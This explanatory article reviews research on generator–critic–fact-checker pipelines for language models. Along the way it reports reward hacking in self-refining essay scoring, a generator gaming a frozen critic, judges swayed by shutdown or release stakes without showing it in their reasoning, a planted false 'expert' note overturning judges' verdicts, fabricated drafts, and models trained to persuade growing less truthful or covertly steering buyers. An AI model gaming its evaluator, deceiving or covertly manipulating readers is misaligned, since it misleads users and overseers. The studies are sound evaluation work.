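RLAC used less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune-FS, and its biographies contained fewer errors but also slightly fewer correct facts. On four-sentence biographies, the scores were closer (0.796 for RLAC and 0.786 for FactTune-FS), and RLAC used 38,400 checks compared with 168,735 for FactTune-FS. RLAC saves more checks on longer biographies because FactTune-FS has to check every additional claim. The experiment used FactScore for both training and final evaluation, so it would not reveal errors that FactScore tends to miss.

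RLAC's score fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still poor at finding errors. The critic often flagged minor or nonexistent errors, so the generator learned little from its early feedback.

The gains on code were smaller. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score across several sets of programming problems from 55.1 to 56.6. AceCoder-Rule, which trains on the results of a prepared set of tests, reached 55.9. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests in training, and AceCoder-Rule ran 41 times as many, about 7.86 million. Much of that difference comes from the amount of training data, since RLAC used 2,000 problems and AceCoder-Rule about 22,000. RLAC ran about 96 tests per problem and AceCoder-Rule about 357, so the critic's choice of tests reduced the number per problem by at most about three-quarters.

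*RLAC* also tried freezing the critic while the generator continued to train. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained critic, but the generator reached that score by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.77 correct facts, compared with 21.58 with the trained critic and 19.62 before any training. The generator also learned to avoid the kinds of error that the frozen critic looked for, and soon about 81% of the claims this critic flagged as false were true. For the trained critic, the figure was about 60% by the sixteenth round.

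The same thing happened with code. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A prompted critic is frozen too, so a developer who trains a generator against one should expect a similar decline. The result applies less directly to a single pipeline run, where the generator's weights are also fixed.

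### MADA-RL: a reward for correcting the majority

*MADA-RL* uses mathematics problems with known answers, so it needs no validator to judge the critic's objections. The critic gives its own answer and earns the most reward when it is right and the generators were wrong. Objecting to a correct answer only loses reward, so the critic has no incentive to disagree with everything.

The test used three generators followed by three critics, all built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Together they averaged 41.9% accuracy on five problem sets, compared with 39.9% when copies of the original model filled all six roles. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, and the original model did so on 18.5%.

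Little of this improvement can be credited to the unusual reward. When the researchers trained critics without subtracting the generators' accuracy, the system reached 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference between the two versions could easily be chance (p = 0.095). The effect might be small because the generators' accuracy lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by the same amount. Apart from a minor bonus for short answers, a right answer therefore always earns a reward 2 points higher than a wrong one, so the critic has the same incentive to be right however accurate the generators were.

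*MADA-RL* did not compare its system with a majority vote among answers generated with the same total compute. That comparison matters to anyone considering using the system, which took nearly 34,000 tokens per question.

### Slack's "weakly adversarial" critic

Slack, the workplace messaging company, uses a prompted critic in a system that investigates security alerts. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a director model that asks questions and four expert models that search for answers in areas such as cloud systems and source code. The critic then scores each expert's findings for credibility. Slack calls the relationship between the critic and the experts "weakly adversarial". The critic looks for unsupported claims and bad interpretations, but it can also conclude that a finding is sound.

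In one case, an expert judged that a monitoring process handled its credentials securely, but the critic noticed that a credential was visible in the process's command line. Although the original alert had been about something else, the director turned the investigation to this problem, and Slack passed it to the team responsible for the service.

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* gives the scores for 170,000 findings:

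| Critic's label | Score | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy: several sources agree | 0.9–1.0 | 37.7% |
| Highly plausible: one source supports it | 0.7–0.89 | 25.4% |
| Plausible: the evidence is mixed | 0.5–0.69 | 11.1% |
| Speculative: the evidence is poor | 0.3–0.49 | 10.4% |
| Misguided: no evidence, or evidence misread | 0.0–0.29 | 15.4% |

The spread of scores shows that the critic neither approves everything nor objects to everything. The scores could still be wrong, and Slack published no comparison with human reviewers.

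Slack acknowledges that the critic can also make mistakes and takes several precautions. The critic runs on a stronger model than the experts and judges only the findings they submit, because models tend to invent more when questions are open-ended. It can also open the records behind a finding and see how the expert searched for them. In a separate step, it builds a timeline from the credible findings and drops any that conflict with the wider evidence. This should remove many invented findings, though it could also remove a true one that doesn't fit the timeline. The critic then lists the most important gaps in the timeline, up to three, and can list fewer so that it doesn't have to invent any.

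### Experiments with human devil's advocates

Organisations have long tried something similar with people by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the group. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this role with sincere disagreement in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured less than $150,000. Each then read messages that appeared to come from the other three members but had been written in advance by the researchers. In some groups, everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a much larger sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards,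 participants who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their own position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the solutions people proposed to a management problem. The researchers' accomplice typed the same objections in every group over eight rounds. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the advocate who believed the argument did not, although the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had assigned the role.

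Because the words were the same, the effect must have come from how people regarded the speaker. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, since they cannot change that person's mind. This may not apply to a language model, which might respond only to the words of a critique. But if the generator's context says that the critic had instructions to disagree, the generator might discount valid objections. A developer could test this by sending the same critique with and without that information. The experiments measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it, not whether a devil's advocate finds more errors, which is the main job of a critic in a pipeline.

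Other studies report more favorable results for an assigned devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that earlier research found groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that involved no conflict. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate reduced groups' tendency to seek information that supported their existing view, although genuine disagreement reduced it more. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found the same ranking in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, gave groups a series of investment decisions. Groups that already disagreed and also had a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep funding a losing choice.

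*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which human advocates argued weakly for positions they did not hold, and their colleagues came to dislike them. A model critic has no working relationships to damage, but it can still produce superficial objections.

Nemeth describes a more demanding exercise in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After an investment firm decides to buy a stock, it has someone spend several days writing a detailed case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. She thinks this comes close to sincere dissent because the writer has to seriously consider that the decision may be wrong. The nearest equivalent in a pipeline would be a critic with the time and tools to research its objections, for example by looking up the district's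 arsenic readings before criticizing the well proposal.

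## Why show the critic things that are kept from the fact-checker?

The critic and the fact-checker answer different questions, so they need different material. The critic judges how well a proposal will compete, which depends on who reads it, how they score it and what else they have received. The fact-checker needs none of this to decide whether a survey supports a figure, because that depends only on the figure, the survey and the meaning of the words. Several recent systems follow the rule that each stage should see only what it needs to answer its question.

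*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a system that writes analysis problems for finance, law and other professions. One agent works out a reference answer from quoted evidence. A second agent gets the same evidence and a description of what to work out, and has to reach its own answer. It doesn't see the reference answer, because it might just agree with it. A third agent compares the two answers and looks for the cause of any difference. This comparison exposed a defect in the problem itself for 5.9% of the candidate finance problems and 16.2% of the candidate law problems.

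### Dividing the material for the well proposal

The table applies the rule to the charity's proposal to test village wells.

| Material | Critic | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | All of it | One claim, with any words needed to read it |
| The foundation's brief | Yes | Only if the claim is about the brief |
| Who will read the proposal | Yes | No |
| How the foundation scores proposals | Yes | No |
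| Rival drafts | Yes | No |
| What the charity loses if it fails | If it affects the advice | No |
| The district well survey | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Definitions of "household" and "untested well" | Only those the reader will have | Yes |
| The generator's reasoning | No | No |

The charity usually won't have its competitors' applications, but it may have proposals the foundation funded in earlier years, or the pipeline may write several competing drafts. If last year's winner tested twice as many wells for the same money, the critic should point this out, even though every sentence in the charity's draft is true.

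The fact-checker needs the definitions because a word in a source can have an unexpected meaning. In the survey, "untested" might mean that nobody has tested the well in the past five years, while a reader would take it to mean "never tested".

### How irrelevant material can bias a verdict

Let c be a claim, e the source, d the definitions and r everything else, such as the rival drafts and the size of the grant. The right verdict depends only on c, e and d, so for any two versions of the rest, r₁ and r₂, a perfect fact-checker gives

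V(c, e, d, r₁) = V(c, e, d, r₂).

If the fact-checker's yes-or-no verdict on a claim changes when only the extra material changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A developer can therefore look for bias from this material without knowing which claims are true, by checking the same claims with and without it. Models vary from run to run, so the developer needs to repeat each check several times.

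Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, did this with information about stakes. They collected 1,520 model responses, ranging from safe to openly harmful, and had three judge models score each response under four conditions. One condition was neutral. In each of the other three, they told the judge in one sentence that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of users.

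The judges usually became more lenient. The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users. A keyword search of that model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a developer who read the reasoning would not have noticed the bias.

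In two sets of safety tests, the judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues counted the ties as leniency in their significance test, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. The judges were also deciding whether text was safe, which is more a matter of opinion than whether a survey contains a number, so a fact-checker told that the charity will close without the grant may be less easily swayed than they were.

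Other people's opinions can have a larger effect. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an agent had completed a task. They added a false note saying a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judge models and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces the effect of chance.

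In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent anyway because of the note giving the expert's supposed opinion. In 67% to 75% of the verdicts that the note spoiled, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Giving a fact-checker better tools would not fix this, because it had already found the answer.

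A developer who has to pass a critic's suspicion to the fact-checker can reduce the risk by wording it as a question. Brown and colleagues found that telling the judge in a note that an error existed influenced it far more than asking it to check for one. So "Does the survey count households or people?" is safer than "An expert says that the household figure is wrong."

Even a label can change a model's verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured creative writing labelled as new over writing labelled as old. Swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 16%, and those of a Gemini model by 4%.

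There is also evidence that fact-checking verdicts are fairly stable. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes tests of biased prompts in a fact-checking system that used Llama 3.1. About half of the retrieved documents differed between conditions, but the final verdicts shifted by only 0% to 4%. Even if the bias is sometimes small, there is still a case for hiding the rivals and stakes, because they cannot help the fact-checker. Removing them does no harm, provided that the removed text contains no words needed to understand the claim.

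### What a claim loses outside the draft

A fact-checker that sees a claim without its context can't always tell what the claim means. Suppose the draft says, "Most of them have never been tested." The fact-checker cannot know whether "them" refers to wells, villages or households, and if it guesses wrong, it might reject a true claim or approve a false one.

The pipeline can fix this by rewriting the sentence so that it makes sense alone: "Most wells in the district have never been tested for arsenic." But the rewriting takes another model call, which can introduce an error. If it adds "in the district" when the draft was about one village, the fact-checker will check a claim that isn't in the draft. It is safer to pass along the original sentence, the sentences around it and the rewritten version.

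Chen and colleagues have an agent check whether each piece of evidence matches the analysis in five respects, which also make a useful list of what a claim should carry with it:

- **Entity:** the district, or one village in it.
- **Period:** this year's survey, or one from ten years ago.
- **Unit:** people or households.
- **Basis:** measured arsenic levels, or estimates from nearby wells.
- **Population:** all wells, or only those in use.

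A claim can also be true on its own but misleading in context. One of Chen and colleagues' finance problems concerns SouthState, a bank whose allowance for credit losses (the money it sets aside for loans it expects to go bad) rose 33% in six months. A fact-checker given only that claim would correctly approve it. But the bank's total loans grew 39% over the same period, so the allowance fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. A report that used the 33% rise as evidence of riskier loans would be wrong.

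Checking claims one at a time also misses contradictions between them. The well proposal could give the number of people as 40,000 on one page and 60,000 on another, each with a source that supports it. Noticing this requires reading the whole draft, which the critic already does, so a developer can add a check for internal consistency to its instructions.

### "Contextual Drag": the pull of a wrong draft

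Neither stage in the table sees the generator's reasoning, because of anchoring: seeing an answer or argument first tends to pull a later judgement toward it. Suppose the draft says that testing 8,000 wells at $20 each will cost $180,000. A fact-checker that sees only the number of wells and the price will probably calculate $160,000, but one that first reads confident reasoning ending in $180,000 may repeat a mistake from it.

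Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this pull with 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Each model attempted them with no draft in its context, then with one or two incorrect drafts by other models or itself. The researchers told it to verify each draft before writing a new solution, and sampled 16 answers per question in each condition.

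The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-20B lost far more. The strongest models lost little, though they had little room to improve and were tested only on mathematics.

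To find out what the models were taking from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. One solution for 1, 4, 7 and 8 is (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). A solution forms a tree, with multiplication at the top of this one, the two subtractions below it and the numbers at the ends. They measured the difference between two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions whose trees were closer to the draft's than those they wrote without seeing it. The models were reusing the draft's structure even when they didn't copy its answer.

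Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not stop scores from falling on most of the tests, and the new solutions still resembled the draft. When the models worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse.

Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found a mistake in a draft helped somewhat. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high school students, its score when given one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% with no draft. But the fine-tuned model also made less use of correct drafts.

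The experiment deliberately showed models wrong drafts, so it does not measure the average effect of seeing a draft; correct drafts generally helped. The models also had to solve a problem again, not judge someone else's answer, so the results apply most directly to a generator revising its own work or a fact-checker that has to recalculate a figure. They are weaker evidence about a fact-checker that only looks up a number in a survey.

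### Reviewing in a fresh session

The simplest way to remove the generator's reasoning is to start the review with an empty context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had five errors planted in each, 150 in total, and compared four kinds of review.

In the table, precision is the percentage of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the percentage of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

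| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review in the original session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| A second review in the original session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| A fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| A fresh session without the request | Only the work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

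A review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). But its small advantage over a single review in the original session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A developer who wants a second review should therefore start a new session for it, but Song's results do not show that a new session is better for the first review.

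The paper's first version reported a significant advantage over a single review. Song withdrew that conclusion after an audit found that 92% of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them, and so excluded the run. The fresh reviews were also in English, while the reviews in the original session were in Korean, so the significant difference between them may not come entirely from the context.

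In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the same work and added reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing model families.

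Song also tested whether reviewers from other companies did better without the original request. Hiding it changed GPT-5.4's F1 from 32.3 to 32.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.8 to 29.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.0 to 27.0. Song suggests that reviewers who cannot check a document against its requirements may look harder at its internal logic. But Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

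Song's earlier report, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), found that a single fresh review had the best F1 on 25 of the 30 pieces of work, ahead of designs with several rounds of review. In a later paper, Song reports that a second round increased false alarms by 62%, but doesn't rely on the earlier report's conclusions.

Software can still pass an old judgement into a fresh session. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists several routes, including a score attached to a revised draft and a label from an earlier stage. A developer who starts a new session for the fact-checker but sends it a file named "rejected_draft_3" has not fully separated it from the earlier judgement.

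### When the writer and judge share a history

A shared history can also distort a critic's scores, as Pan, He and colleagues showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model acted as both author and judge, with a separate prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, then the author revised it.

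The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same five-round series.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. This divergence is reward hacking, and it occurred without any training. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

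To find the cause, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge's scores and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The amount of history alone cannot explain this. The gap was smaller when one role saw three rounds and the other saw one than when each saw one, even though the two roles saw more history in total. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

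They also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh context, without the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. Since the model and rubric were the same, GPT-3.5's general scoring tendencies alone don't explain the inflated scores. A developer can check a critic the same way, by having a second copy of it score the final draft without the earlier drafts and feedback.

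With only 23 essays in each setting, a gap that is not statistically significant could still be real. GPT-4 also scored the essays higher than humans did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the problem was milder. Both models are now several generations old, and the effect may be smaller in current ones. The strongest models in Cheng and colleagues' tests also resisted wrong drafts fairly well. However, Brown and colleagues found that a false expert opinion misled the Claude judges about as easily as it misled the open models, so a more capable model is not necessarily a more independent judge.

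### From Chain-of-Verification to Apodex 1.1

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) described an early way to isolate a fact-check. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft.

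For example, a draft might list Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. In the factored version, the prompt contains only the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", so the model can answer "Chicago" without first reading its own mistake. But the answer still comes from the model's memory, and if that memory is wrong, the model may repeat the error.

Current systems also give the reviewer sources. In Apodex 1.1, a system of cooperating agents (Apodex, 2026), each verifier receives a specific claim, its supporting evidence and any requirement the finished work must meet. The verifier tries to disprove the claim by searching for a counterexample, consulting a different kind of source, or checking names, dates, numbers and formulas. If the claim fails, the verifier reports which claim it was, the evidence against it and the repair needed.

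The fact-checker doesn't solve the whole problem again, because a second attempt by a similar model could introduce new errors. If the fact-checker for the well proposal wrote its own estimate of how many people are at risk, the pipeline would have two doubtful estimates and no clear way to choose between them. The fact-checker is much less likely to make a mistake when asked only whether page 12 of the survey says 40,000 people. The system in *Refute-or-Promote* restricts some reviewers further, showing them only the claim.

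### GANDR: separate contexts for a legal answer

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers legal questions with a generator and a critic that use the same model in separate contexts. The critic sees the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, the same material a lawyer checking the answer would have. It doesn't see the generator's reasoning. It splits the explanation into separate claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attributed to the wrong source. Its job is fact-checking, although Qian and colleagues call it a critic.

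The GANDR paper contrasts GANDR with methods whose reviewer works in the generator's context, and it includes Chain-of-Verification among them. That description fits the joint version of Chain-of-Verification but not the factored version.

GANDR answered 70.8% of 185 legal questions correctly with every citation pointing to a passage it had retrieved. The best alternative, a single model with a similar writing format and a self-check, reached 59.5%. This is weak evidence for separate contexts because the critic almost never changed an answer. GANDR accepted 98.6% of drafts in the first round because they passed a simple format check, and no rewrite turned a failing draft into a passing one. Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the generator's instructions and the rule for accepting drafts, not to the critic.

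In another test, a draft could pass only if it scored at least 95% on the critic's check of individual claims. Strict accuracy fell to 48.1%. The critic was not reliable enough for such a high threshold, so the system rewrote almost every answer, and the rewrites made the answers worse.

The critic was more useful as a guide for human readers. Two people with legal training assessed 148 claims. They agreed with 80% of the critic's flags for poor support, and the critic flagged 88% of the claims they judged poorly supported. A lawyer could use these flags to decide what to check first. But the researchers did not test a critic that could read the generator's reasoning, so these figures don't show whether hiding that reasoning helped.

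### Artificial Organisations: hiding the sources from the critic

Other systems also withhold the history but differ in how they handle sources. In *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for running research projects, the critic receives the hypothesis, plan, results and evaluation criteria without the reasoning that produced them. In the writing assistant from *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer reads the current document and the writing goal but not the conversation between the author and the assistant. It can look up sources to verify a claim.

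*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) presents a document-writing system that withholds all sources from the critic. The idea comes from human institutions, which divide responsibilities and limit what each person can see rather than assume that every employee is reliable. A journal, for example, may hide an author's name from reviewers.

A critic that has seen good evidence for a claim may accept a bad argument for it. Suppose the well proposal says only that the district's wells are "a serious danger". A critic that has read the survey, which gives the arsenic levels, may find the sentence convincing. The foundation's reviewer won't have read the survey and may ask, "How serious?" A critic that also hasn't read it is more likely to notice that the draft never gives the levels.

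The table shows what each stage can see.

| Stage | Waites's name | Sources | Task description | Draft | Earlier feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Composer | Yes | Yes | Writes it | Yes |
| Fact-checker | Corroborator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Critic | Critic | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the critic receives only the draft and task description in Waites's summary table, but in the text it also has a function for listing feedback documents, including the fact-checker's reports. If the critic reads these reports, it can learn a good deal about the sources and how the fact-checker judged earlier drafts.

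Waites enforces the limits through software. The critic has no function for listing or opening the source documents, so it cannot read them even if prompted to. This is more reliable than giving it the documents and asking it to ignore them.

Each draft must pass the fact-checker before the critic scores it from 0 to 100, based on how likely a good academic journal would be to accept it. The process usually ends when the score reaches 85.

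This division is compatible with the one for the well proposal, since a developer could keep the survey from the critic and the rival drafts from the fact-checker. However, Waites's fact-checker also receives the task description and the whole draft. It therefore has more context for reading each claim than the verifier in Apodex 1.1, but also more material that could influence it.

### What happened in 474 projects

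Waites ran 474 writing projects with Claude 4.5 models in January and February 2026. Of these, 327 finished, 86 failed, 60 were stopped early and one was still running at the time of analysis. A completed project cost an average of $0.29 in model fees.

The fact-checker reviewed 733 drafts and judged 381 of them, or 52%, to be fabricated. A draft received this label if it had even one claim that the supplied documents did not support, even if the claim was true. In one series, the fact-checker rejected six drafts in a row about how the system itself worked. Some of the features they described did exist, but the documents did not describe them properly. The drafts passed after people improved the documentation.

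The 52% counts every draft the fact-checker reviewed, including early ones that the generator later corrected, so it does not mean that half of the finished documents contained fabrications. Of the 167 projects with recorded verdicts, 94 had both rejected and accepted drafts.

Accepting or rejecting drafts by coin toss would also produce a nearly even split, so the split does not show, as Waites argues it does, that the fact-checker was telling good drafts from bad ones. To show that the verdicts were right, people would have to check a sample of them against the sources, and Waites did not report such a check.

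For 98 projects with complete scores, the critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points from first draft to last. Waites also expresses this as a 79% improvement, which is the average of each project's percentage gain. Projects with low first scores have a large effect on that average. For example, a rise from 28 to 92 counts as 229%.

More importantly, the score comes from the system's own critic. The generator revised each draft in response to that critic, usually until the critic accepted it, so a higher final score was almost guaranteed. Pan and colleagues' essays show that such a score can rise while human readers see no improvement. The 79% is therefore not evidence that the documents got better.

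### The assignment that could not be done

In one project, the generator had to summarise the main themes, authors and ideas of a literature review. But the document it received was only a record of a partly failed search for papers, with titles, authors' names and short extracts. An honest summary of the themes was impossible. The generator made five attempts:

| Attempt | What the generator wrote | Result |
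|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and ideas | Rejected by the fact-checker |
| 2 | An explanation that the source did not fit the task, and a request for clarification | Rejected, with no document to check |
| 3 | A plain list of the papers | Passed the fact-checker, scored 28 by the critic |
| 4 | A refusal to invent themes, with four alternatives | Scored 85 |
| 5 | A fuller refusal, with ways to prevent the problem | Scored 92 |

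Waites sees this as a case in which the structure of the system made honesty the best strategy. The fact-checker blocked the invented version and the critic gave the bare list a low score, so the generator, which had no instruction to refuse, did best by explaining the problem and proposing what to do instead.

The case also shows a drawback of hiding the sources from the critic. The list in the third attempt was honest, but the critic could not see that the source contained too little to support anything better. Similarly, a critic reviewing the well proposal without the survey might keep flagging the missing number of children who have fallen ill, although nobody has collected that figure. The fact-checker could catch an invented figure, but only after a wasted round. A developer could avoid this by giving the critic a short list of what the sources cover, without their contents.

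The system may also have borrowed the idea of a principled refusal from material it had access to about how institutions encourage honest behaviour. It was helping to write a paper about itself at the time. Waites acknowledges this possibility and mentions an earlier project in which the generator moved toward refusal without having seen the theory. Two cases are too few to settle the question.

The larger problem is that Waites did not run the same assignments with a single agent, or with a critic that could read the sources, so the fact-checker alone might have produced the same results. Waites accepts that the work is not definitive evidence and proposes comparing the system with a single agent and with a version that only tells the critic not to use the sources. People also supervised the projects throughout, choosing the sources and deciding when to give up, so some of the success may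 be due to them.

### How to test the full arrangement

None of these experiments paired a critic that sees rivals and stakes with a fact-checker that does not. Song's comparison of reviewers with and without the original request comes closest, but those reviewers looked for every kind of fault in a whole document. Gupta and colleagues varied the stakes, but they were studying safety verdicts.

A direct test could begin with 200 claims from funding proposals, half of them supported by their sources and half not. The same fact-checker would assess every claim under four conditions:

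| | Without rivals and stakes | With rivals and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim, source and definitions only** | Condition A | Condition B |
| **The whole draft as well** | Condition C | Condition D |

Comparing A with B would show how much the rivals and stakes bias the verdict, and comparing A with C would show whether the fact-checker needs the rest of the draft to understand the claims. The researchers should count wrongly approved and wrongly rejected claims separately. If the stakes made the fact-checker approve ten more false claims and ten more true ones, its overall accuracy would stay the same, but ten more false claims would reach the foundation.

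The critic would need its own test, in which it advises on the same drafts with and without the rival proposals. People who have awarded grants would then choose between the revised versions without knowing which was which. The critic's own scores would not be enough, for the same reason as in Waites's projects.

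## What happens when one stage wants a winning draft and another an accurate one?

An accurate draft is often the most likely to win. If the foundation's reviewer knows the district, the claim that 40,000 households drink from untested wells will look wrong at once, and the reviewer may doubt the rest of the proposal. Changing "households" to "people" then serves both the critic's goal and the fact-checker's. The two goals differ when the reader can't see an error or prefers a confident claim to a careful one.

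Suppose a false claim raises the chance of winning by g if the reader misses it and lowers it by h if the reader notices, and the reader notices with probability q. On average, the claim helps when

(1 − q)g > qh, which is the same as q < g/(g + h).

If g is 5 percentage points and h is 30, the false claim improves the draft's chances on average whenever the reader catches it less than one time in seven. A critic whose only goal is winning should then recommend including the claim. The fact-checker is therefore most needed for claims the foundation cannot check.

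Readers can fail to notice that an AI assistant is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one. With an AI assistant prompted to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored title to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistants weren't necessarily lying, but a one-line goal in a prompt was enough to change what most readers chose.

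### "Moloch's Bargain"

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience and measured how this affected their honesty. In three separate tasks, the models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

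For each product, candidate or article, training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two competing messages.
2. Twenty simulated buyers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on the messages and chose one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write the message that the majority had chosen.

A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources and flagged any that were false or misleading.

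The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
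| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the errors were small. A news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but a trained model's post put the number at 80. A pitch for a watch case described the case as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The starting rates were low, so the relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Misleading sales pitches by Qwen rose by 40%, from about 9 to 13, but when GPT-4o assessed the untrained model's pitches three times, its results varied by about as much. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, even though the audience came to prefer those posts.

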